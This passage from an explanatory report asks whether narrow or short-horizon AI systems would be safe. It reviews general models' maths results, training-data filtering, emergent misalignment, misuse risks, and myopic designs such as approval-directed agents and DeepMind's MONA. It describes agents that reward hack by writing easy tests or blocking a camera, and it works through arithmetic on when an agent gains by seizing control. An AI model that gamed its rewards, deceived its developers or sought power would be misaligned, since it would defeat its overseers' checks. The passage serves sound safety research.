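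Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported at the launch that Microsoft planned to build its own "frontier models", the industry's term for the most capable general models. By September 2026 Microsoft had put a code of conduct for its models out for public consultation. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic's Claude training could have a 'disastrous impact'* quotes Suleyman's promise to "happily trade some autonomy for control". The other points it highlights are that people matter more than AI, that Microsoft won't rush into a superintelligence that could get round its safeguards, and that AI should make people sharper. None of these points limits a model to one field. CNA's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness* reports that Suleyman also told Reuters that month that everyone in the industry aimed "to control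 a superintelligence".

### What general models have done in mathematics

General models have begun to produce their own research. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, partly because people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

In February 2026, eleven leading mathematicians set AI developers a test called First Proof, with ten unpublished problems from their own research. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). The company first claimed that the model had solved six, but it probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

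Progress after that was quick. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that experts wrote to be hard for AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Our World in Data points out that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the collection, which is a weakness of the test. But by then there was also evidence from previously unsolved problems.

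OpenAI announced in August that Astra had solved ten problems, each open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets anyone use a computer to check every step of an argument. Scientific American reported that experts agreed the results were exciting but found that two of the best used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

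A Lean check establishes only that the theorem written in the code follows from the axioms, so somebody still has to confirm that this is the theorem people care about. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper.

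On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. An unreleased model produced them after the company gave it about 4,000 problems. Each result used, on average, as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all have a real part of exactly ½. The manuscript claims to show that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. In Roberts's article *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that a person who proved this would get an instant Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

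OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, which invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that it revised fourteen more. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) cites a count of 127 papers that had checking code when they were released.

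By late November about 42 per cent of the main results, or roughly 156 if each family has one, had a Lean version. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the others to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some of the writing is so poor that specialists can't follow it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

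OpenAI's account of how it got the results is harder to confirm than the proofs. The company says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it hasn't released the model or the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until other people can repeat the work. Outsiders can't yet check OpenAI's further claim, from 26 October, that its model has settled part of a prize problem about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

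Even on a cautious reading, a general model has produced a large amount of new and correct mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers that use it, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Drexler's critics think a set of separate specialists would struggle to make such connections, though this example is entirely within mathematics.

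### An enzyme that somebody may already have found

The evidence from biology is weaker. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its biologists had asked for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* says that 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. CRISPR has a similar pattern, so Anthropic suggested that the new system might lead to a new way of editing genes.

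Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist in Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group hadn't published its work, but it had used Claude for much of that time and shared key findings with it. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on those findings. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

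Mestre's complaint lends some support to the finding, since a second group says it saw the same pattern, but it casts doubt on who was first and how much the AI worked out unaided. Nobody has yet shown what the biological system does or that it can edit a gene, and the work hasn't been peer reviewed. Claude seems to have done in a day a search that Anthropic says would take an experienced scientist weeks or months. The slow work of testing in a laboratory whether the pattern is useful has barely begun.

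### Specialists or generalists?

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, allows a rough comparison of specialised and general systems. In 2024 DeepMind entered two specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. People had to translate the problems into formal language, and the programs took up to three days to solve some of them. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. In 2025 general language models from DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, working in ordinary English and within the students' time limit of nine hours over two days. The problems were different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but being general clearly hadn't made the language models worse at olympiad mathematics.

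Mathematics may not need general ability. Companies have spent far more on general models than on specialised provers, and nobody knows how well a system trained only on proofs would have done with the same money. Mathematics should suit such a system very well, because Lean can check millions of attempts without human help.

Protein structure and weather look different again, because specialised systems in these fields have learnt from measurements that no amount of reading can replace. A general model can predict a protein's shape better by running AlphaFold than by reasoning. Developers increasingly combine general and specialised systems. Claude for Life Sciences, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, connects a general model to laboratory notebooks, databases and software for analysing single cells. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences with human-level performance at some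 tasks* (Buntz, 2025) gives the company's figures, including a score of 0.83 on a test of understanding laboratory protocols, against 0.79 for people. It also repeats a claim that a drug company cut the time it takes to write clinical documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes.

This arrangement connects work across fields, but it relies on the sort of system the field-by-field plan was meant to avoid. The alternative is for people to make the connections, using specialised systems such as AlphaFold as tools. That seems a good trade-off in medicine, where losing six months to coordination between chemists and biologists adds little to seven years of trials. It is a worse one for the transition benefits. Safety research is limited by how quickly the thinking gets done, so similar delays would matter more, and it has no archive of 50,000 solved cases from which a specialised system could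 learn.

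## Can a capable system be kept narrow, and is a narrow system safe?

The basic safety argument for narrow systems is that a system that has learnt nothing about people has little chance of deceiving them, even if it is very capable and its developers can't tell what it is aiming at. AlphaFold, for example, learnt from protein data that doesn't describe people, computer networks or AlphaFold itself, so it couldn't plan against anyone even if it had a reason to.

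### The case for ignorance

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out the argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean anything in a system that predicts or imitates how people think, including what people approve of. They imagine an AI that designs a transport network for a new city. Engineers first test it on made-up cities, where its designs look sensible and come with good arguments. If the AI has learnt only about transport, the engineers' approval is independent evidence that the designs are good. If it has also learnt what engineers like, a bad design may pass because it appeals to them.

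As an invented example, suppose that half of the designs are good, and that the engineers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Then 90 per cent of the approved designs are good. But if the AI can make bad designs look good, so that the engineers approve 80 per cent of them, only about 53 per cent of the approved designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that her marks no longer show how much she knows.

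Keeping the AI ignorant of people doesn't completely remove this problem. If the engineers keep rejecting designs and adjusting the AI until one passes, they may select a design that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when the engineers change the system, not every time the AI searches for a design.

They think a system's ignorance also limits the damage from programming mistakes. If someone accidentally reverses a plus or minus sign in a puzzle solver's goal, the solver will be bad at puzzles. The same mistake in a system built to satisfy human preferences could make it work against them. A system that knew no psychology would also be much less able to hide its activity or manipulate its users.

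Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a narrow system he calls STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it was not modelling anything else. He thinks such a system could bring huge economic gains and cure major illnesses, so it might provide many of the main benefits of superintelligence.

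Hubinger sees a gap in the safety case, though. A model that considers only its own subject could still create a second model that considers other things. To prevent this, developers might have to stop the first model from searching for plans at all, or make sure it is myopic.

STEM AI would also provide few of the transition benefits, because making an AI do what people want requires thinking about people, which STEM AI must not do. Hubinger worries that STEM AI's inventions could make advanced AI easier to build but no easier to align.

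Some useful jobs are also hard to describe without mentioning people. A chemist can ask for a molecule that binds to a certain protein while saying almost nothing about people, but a city that wants a good transport network has to explain what passengers care about. If planners write this down as an exact objective themselves, they will probably leave something out. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this difficulty and add that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them.

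### Why a narrow skill may need a broad education

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested whether a network can always learn a narrow skill by practising only that skill. They gave small networks strings of 64 zeros and ones, along with four switches that each stood for four positions in the string. With one switch on, the network had to work out whether that switch's four positions held an odd or even number of ones. With all four on, it had to do the same for all 16 positions together. The network had to learn from examples which positions each switch stood for.

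None of the 40 networks that practised only the 16-position task learnt it within two billion examples. When networks also practised the four simpler tasks, 27 of 40 learnt it, usually within 200 million examples.

This is because a network does no better than chance on the hard task until it has found all 16 positions. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. The simpler tasks let the network find the positions four at a time, and then it only has to combine four answers.

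If medicine is similar, a system may have to learn a lot of chemistry and statistics before it can design treatments, which would make it less narrow. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The simpler tasks that helped were also parts of the harder one. The experiment therefore shows that a system may need to learn more than its final task, but it doesn't show that the system needs to learn about everything.

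### Cutting a general model down

Developers could instead train a general model and then remove the skills they don't want. This would be easy if each skill had its own part of the network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated skills, then deleted the neurons that contributed least to the first. Even when they deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the first skill, a little retraining often restored some of the second. How much the two skills overlapped within a network depended on its random starting point.

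Extra training before the deletions solved the problem in these small networks. The networks practised only the first skill, while a penalty pushed them to use fewer neurons. Afterwards, the researchers couldn't recover the second skill, no matter how many neurons they deleted.

They also tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, into a specialist in the programming language Python. Deleting parts of it and retraining the rest took much less data than training a new model of the same size. But deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that no particular part of the model was responsible for its ability in Python. The researchers didn't check what else the smaller models could still do, so they didn't show that the models were narrow.

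Michaud and colleagues don't know whether very strong narrow systems are possible. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to extract the ones they want. But if its abilities all come from one general way of thinking, a narrow system without it may never perform as well as the general model.

### Leaving subjects out of the training data

Removing knowledge from a trained model is hard, so developers might do better to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the total. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents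 to a small classifier and kept those it judged harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

Anyone who always picks the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as an unfiltered model.

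The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Developers usually add safeguards after training, and an attacker with a copy of the model can typically remove them with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). The filtered models still resisted relearning what they lacked after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

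But when O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the summary of a relevant scientific paper, the model could use it to answer questions. A model with a search engine could therefore regain much of what the filter removed. Another technique, which scrambles the model's internal activity on forbidden subjects, prevented this. No combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

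The models were also weak for their size, and a multiple-choice test measures knowledge of facts, not the ability to do laboratory work. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which requires no special knowledge, or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) refined the method by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Models can learn a surprising amount from short fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine, which they used as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject.

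Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one 30th of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They were slightly worse than unfiltered models at biology, but not at other subjects. Filtering worked better on larger models, although these also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to catch up with unfiltered ones.

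These experiments produced general models with a gap in their knowledge, but for narrowness to make a system safe, the system would have to know its own field and almost nothing about people, computers or itself. Nearly every document on the web reveals something about the people who wrote it, so filtering out information about people would leave very little text. A developer who wanted such a system would do better to start with measurements, formal proofs or, as Kumar and Garrabrant suggest, computer-generated worlds.

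A much more capable system might also work out the missing facts from what it had learnt elsewhere. The models in these experiments were far too weak to test this.

### How one bad lesson spreads

Most specialised AI products are general models that a company has fine-tuned on examples from one field. They keep most of their general knowledge, and the fine-tuning can change how they behave in other fields too. Researchers call one form of this effect "emergent misalignment".

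Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with code that contained security holes, then asked the models general questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models began to give toxic and harmful answers, and that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause it.

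*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of replies to eight questions they had selected, and 6 per cent of replies to 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how far the problem spreads, because the team couldn't choose those questions after seeing which ones produced misaligned answers.

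They also fine-tuned models on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, and the effect largely disappeared. The code alone therefore can't have caused the effect, which also depended on whether the examples showed someone giving dangerous code to a person who hadn't asked for it.

One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about who wrote them. Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is probably untrustworthy in other ways, so the model starts to write like an untrustworthy person on every subject. A rival explanation is that the adjustments that teach a model to write insecure code happen to change its unrelated behaviour as a side effect.

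Later experiments give some support to the first explanation, or at least to the idea that models already contain a bad character that fine-tuning can bring out. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes several of them. A group led by Turner got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Soligo and colleagues then found that models trained on different bad examples had changed internally in nearly the same way. They later argued that it is easier to train a model to behave badly in general than to behave badly in only one area.

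Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of this character in four open models. They found that bad fine-tuning had strengthened patterns of internal activity linked with traits such as deception, manipulation and sarcasm. When they strengthened single patterns in normal models, the models gave misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns, they found many stories about villains and domination.

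*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that this explanation doesn't predict how consistent the bad character will be, or whether that character accounts for everything the model does.

Ordinary testing may also miss the problem. In 2026 Dubiński and colleagues tried several remedies, such as mixing harmless examples into the training data or fine-tuning the model on good examples afterwards. The models then passed general tests but still misbehaved when a question resembled the original bad examples. A medical adviser fine-tuned on flawed advice could therefore pass a general safety test and still give patients harmful answers to medical questions.

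Emergent misalignment depends on training with bad examples, and on a network that has learnt about human characters from human writing. AlphaFold has learnt no such characters for that training to bring out. The findings are therefore a reason to build narrow systems from scratch where the data allow it, and to be wary of the cheaper method of specialising a general model.

### What people could do with a narrow system

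Suppose a company builds a system that is superb at biology and ignorant of everything else. The system can't plot against anyone, but people can still use it to harm others. In other fields, narrowness doesn't even rule out plotting by the system, because its specialty includes knowledge it could use to plot. A system built for hacking must understand computers, and one built for persuasion must contain a detailed model of people.

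Misuse could be catastrophic even though it doesn't count as loss of control. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that reducing one danger can increase the other. Criminals can rely on a general AI agent only if it follows their instructions. A narrow system that answers every question in its field correctly seems at least as reliable for them.

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the greatest danger from superintelligence is the power it would give people. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an AI for help with a virus that could cause a deadly pandemic. Developers can train the AI to refuse, but others can undo that training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus.

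More fundamentally, Nielsen argues that "deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use": it serves harmful purposes as well as good ones. Quantum mechanics helped scientists develop semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons. He thinks they couldn't have had one without the other. His talk is about superintelligence, but this argument applies equally to a system that understands only biology.

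O'Brien and colleagues used a test that covers six categories of worrying knowledge, including research on viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Doctors use the same viruses in gene therapy, so a filter that removed everything about them would make a model safer but much less useful for curing inherited diseases.

Few people want to cause mass death, but some have tried. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. According to a historian whom Nielsen quotes, police found that it had enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed only dozens of people because none worked as well as the cult had hoped. A good scientific adviser might have corrected the cult's mistakes.

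The best reply is that a dangerous system doesn't have to be available to everyone. Very few people have a good reason to use a system that designs viruses, so its owner could keep it on secure computers, check each user's identity and record every question. That would be much harder with a general assistant that millions of people use for everyday tasks, so access to a narrow system is more practical to restrict.

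O'Brien and colleagues suggest a version of this for general models. Developers would filter the dangerous knowledge out of the model and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users could connect to the model. A filtered model can still use documents supplied to it. That is a weakness when anyone can download the model, but in this arrangement it would let approved scientists do their work.

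Governments can also restrict the materials, which Nielsen considers the best objection to his own argument. Companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, regulators can control laboratory equipment, and the police can watch the few groups that want to cause a disaster. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed a bomb could be very simple to make, and his remarks led at least two people to draw up plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built such a bomb, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get.

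Nielsen replies that such controls work only if new abilities arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Armies and open-source developers may also reject the limits a careful company sets. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2024 estimates that open models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones. If the same gap holds for dangerous specialised systems, restricting access to the first one will give defenders perhaps a year.

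A year is useful against hacking, because programmers could use the restricted system to find and fix security holes before attackers had anything as good. It is less useful against a new disease, because a vaccine needs trials and factories. Controlling materials could gain more time. Persuasion may be the hardest to defend against, because it requires no rare materials and there is no quick way to make people harder to persuade.

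Restricting access also leaves control of the system with whoever decides who may use it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that anyone could be trusted with sole control of an obedient general AI. A narrow system gives its owner less power, but a government with the only superhuman hacking system could still do great harm to its rivals and its own citizens.

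## Would a system that cares only about the near term be safe?

A system built for hacking or persuasion has much of the knowledge it would need to seize power. Limiting its time horizon wouldn't remove that knowledge, but it would give the system less reason to use it, because the benefits of power usually take time to arrive.

A system can be myopic in its training or in its goals, and one doesn't guarantee the other. Myopic training adjusts the system only according to how each action scores at the time. A system with myopic goals cares only about what happens soon. Developers choose the training, but safety depends on the goals it produces. A system trained myopically could still have long-term goals, just as a labourer paid at the end of each day may be saving to buy a farm.

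Developers may even want short training to produce long-term goals. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith notes that they could use short episodes to teach a model to plan for the distant future. For example, they might give it ten minutes to write a business plan and score the plan on how well it would serve the company over ten years. He thinks this makes a model more likely to develop goals that reach beyond its training, which could give it a motive to deceive its developers.

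### How much impatience is enough?

One way to make an agent impatient is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step the agent has to wait. Suppose an agent can earn 1 a step for ever by honest work. It could instead spend 10 steps seizing control, earn nothing during that time, and then collect 100 a step for ever. Honest work is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

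and seizing control is worth

100γ¹⁰ + 100γ¹¹ + … = 100γ¹⁰/(1 − γ).

Seizing control therefore pays if 100γ¹⁰ > 1, which means if γ is above about 0.63.

| Discount factor γ | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Value of seizing control, compared with honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 90 times |
| 0.9 | 35% | 35 times |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1 times |

Mild impatience doesn't change the agent's choice. Even with a discount factor of 0.7, which gives a reward ten steps away less than 3 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, the agent does better by seizing control.

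The threshold also depends on facts that developers are unlikely to know. If control gave a reward of 10,000 per step, the agent would seize it at any γ above 0.40. If control gave a reward of 100 per step but took only one step to seize, the threshold would be 0.01.

A fixed cut-off works better when the prize is large. If honest work yields 1 per step, and seizing control yields nothing until it yields 100 at step 11, an agent that counts the next 10 steps in full and ignores everything later gets 10 from honest work and nothing from seizing control. This holds however much control would eventually yield. But if the agent counts 11 steps, it gets 11 from honest work and 100 from seizing control. The cut-off has to be shorter than the fastest possible route to power, and a more capable agent may find a faster one.

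### Letting a person do the looking ahead

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the "approval-directed agent", a design that could let an agent with a very short horizon help with work that takes years, such as curing a disease. At each step, the agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The agent only tries to choose what the overseer would approve of now, and leaves thinking about the long term to the overseer.

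Christiano expects such an agent's failures to be mild. If the overseer is bored and rates actions carelessly, the agent does careless work, and the overseer can notice and correct this. An agent with a slightly wrong long-term goal would have a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction.

The drawback is that the agent acts only on ideas that look good both to it and to the overseer. In chess, it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. A strong program with a weak player as its overseer would therefore play below its ability.

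The overseer also has to rate actions sensibly. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse, and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so the agent will risk the bridge. If the overseer instead rates a safe but slow detour 0.995 whenever the bridge is sound, the detour has the higher expected rating and the agent will take it.

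### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes using physical walls to enforce the cut-off. A computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room.

The agent chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward that counts. Even if it knew how to take over the world, doing so would not increase that reward.

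To learn, the agent sometimes hands an episode over to a human mentor, who chooses the actions. It does this less often as it expects to learn less from doing so. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to do far better in practice. If the operator supplied enough data about cancer, for instance, the agent might propose groundbreaking research that the mentor could never have thought of.

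The assumptions are demanding. No information may leave the room while the door is closed. The agent must also start with lists of possible worlds and possible mentors that include the real ones. In effect, it has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, which no computer could do. The safety argument also depends on the agent believing that no more reward will come once the door opens, but an agent with a mistaken picture of the world might not believe this. The proof covers only what happens in the long run. For the period before that, the 2021 version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, offers only informal arguments.

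Even a perfect version would have an incentive to impress the operator before he left. If he gave high rewards to research proposals that sounded brilliant, the agent would learn to write them that way. The room removes the motive for seizing power, but people who act on the agent's advice face the same risks as users of an oracle.

### How MONA works

Google DeepMind has turned the idea of approval into a training method for language models, called "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", or MONA (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted plan that takes at least two steps. Such plans are hard to catch because each step may look harmless.

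Suppose an agent running experiments changes a setting so that failed runs leave no record, and later reports only the successes. If the report earns a reward, ordinary reinforcement learning also makes the agent more likely to change the setting again. With MONA, changing the setting is rewarded only if it looks useful to an overseer at the time, so an overseer who sees no point in the change won't reward it.

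In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent to choose the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

r(*s*, *a*) + the expected sum of later rewards.

MONA replaces this with

r_I(*s*, *a*) + r_A(*s*, *a*).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer might be a person, a set of written rules or another AI, and can take as long as necessary to judge an action during training. For example, the developers could commission a research project to decide whether a single action deserved approval.

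David Lindner, one of the method's inventors, explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that training no longer passes future rewards back to the current action, so an action that only sets up a later hack gets no credit for it. If the overseer doesn't understand how the hack works, by default nothing encourages the system to set it up.

Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about incentives. They draw a diagram with arrows from each action to the situations it affects, and from those situations to rewards. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards its score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, all later rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. With MONA, only the current reward and the current approval count, so the agent has an incentive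 to control those two and the situation they depend on, but nothing later.

If the approval always matched the true long-term value of an action, assuming the best possible actions afterwards, a MONA agent would act as well as possible. If the approval instead gave the value of each action assuming that a human expert took over afterwards, the agent would do at least as well as that expert. MONA can therefore do better than copying people, but this depends on how well the overseer can judge an action's long-term value.

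### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the clearest experiment, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem in plain English, such as deciding whether a triangle has two equal sides. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct answer, and then wrote a program to pass them.

Another copy of the model scored the tests. A test earned 1 point if its input was valid and its answer was correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. The scorer did not consider how well the ten tests covered the problem. The program's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed, and the test-writing score counted only a tenth as much.

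This made cheating easy. If all ten tests use triangles with two equal sides, a program that always answers "yes" will pass them. Small penalties aside, a model that writes ten varied tests and a program that passes six of them earns 0.1 for the tests and 0.6 for the program, or 0.7 in total. If it writes ten correct but easy tests and its program passes them all, it earns 0.1 for the tests and 1 for the program, or 1.1 in total.

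Ordinary training used the whole total to adjust how the model wrote tests, so the model learnt to write easy ones. MONA used only the 0.1, which was the same either way. In runs with ten random seeds per method, ordinary training led to higher measured rewards, but programs from the models trained with MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both kinds of model tried the cheating strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

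The result is good evidence that MONA removes the pressure to cheat, but weaker evidence that it teaches good behaviour, because the scorer did not reward thorough tests. The varied tests probably came from tendencies the model already had. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

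In a second experiment, ordinary training led a model to use applicants' nationality in loan decisions despite a monitor, while MONA did not.

In the third experiment, an agent played a simple grid game in which it was supposed to push one box into a hole. It earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step, and the game ended when a camera saw a box go in. An agent that blocked the camera's view with a box could score twice. Agents that looked only one step ahead, guided by the overseer's approval, did what the designers wanted. Agents that looked further ahead were more likely to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do well, but there was still a range of horizons at which they did the job without cheating.

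A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to make them take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but always went back to competing, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

MONA has had little independent testing. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined data DeepMind had released from a neural-network version of the grid game. Ordinary agents had ended up cheating 91.5 per cent of the time and doing the intended task 7.7 per cent of the time, while MONA agents never cheated and did the task 99.9 per cent of the time. This confirms the published result, but it isn't a new replication because it used the original data.

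Heath also ran new experiments with an imperfect overseer. One model learnt to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another learnt to predict cheating, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. The best run produced no cheating, but the agent did the task only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath concludes that the agent was undertrained, so we can't tell from this run whether more practice would have taught it to exploit the imperfect overseer.

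The DeepMind team later ran a harder test, starting with an agent that had already learned to block the camera. MONA training removed the habit. This matters for language models because they may have learned bad habits in earlier training.

### Why the overseer can't wait for results

Approving an action only after seeing that it turned out well would undo the method. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues had a second model, which was no longer being trained, finish the job, and used the result in place of the overseer's opinion. Multi-step reward hacking came back because the model in training learnt to set things up so that the second model would score well.

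If an overseer carries out every plan in the real world and uses the final reward to score the earlier steps, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning. Testing the plans in a simulator is a little safer because the agent can't learn tricks that work only in reality, but tricks that also work in the simulator still earn approval.

Even a prediction can bring back reward hacking if it comes from someone who understands more than the overseer. Suppose the overseer uses a prediction market where traders bet on the agent's final reward. A trader who notices a hack will bet on a high reward, since she makes money by being right. The overseer then approves the action without knowing why the price went up.

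The safest overseer approves an action only if it would help him finish the job himself. But he then has to know how to do the whole job, which removes many of the reasons for building the agent. Farquhar and colleagues expect a looser rule to work better in most cases. Under this rule, the overseer predicts how useful an action will be if the agent continues the job, without seeing what the agent does next. He only has to recognise a good step, even if he couldn't have come up with it himself.

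MONA's overseer still judges the likely consequences of the agent's actions, and training rewards the agent for satisfying that judgement. MONA is less strict in this respect than Bengio's Predictor, whose training ignores even the consequences that people expect.

### What MONA can't prevent, and what it gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written a program that recognised the ten test inputs and returned the expected answers. A chatbot can also tell a user what he wants to hear in a single reply. Developers have to catch such behaviour in other ways, for example by giving the overseer better tools for checking an action.

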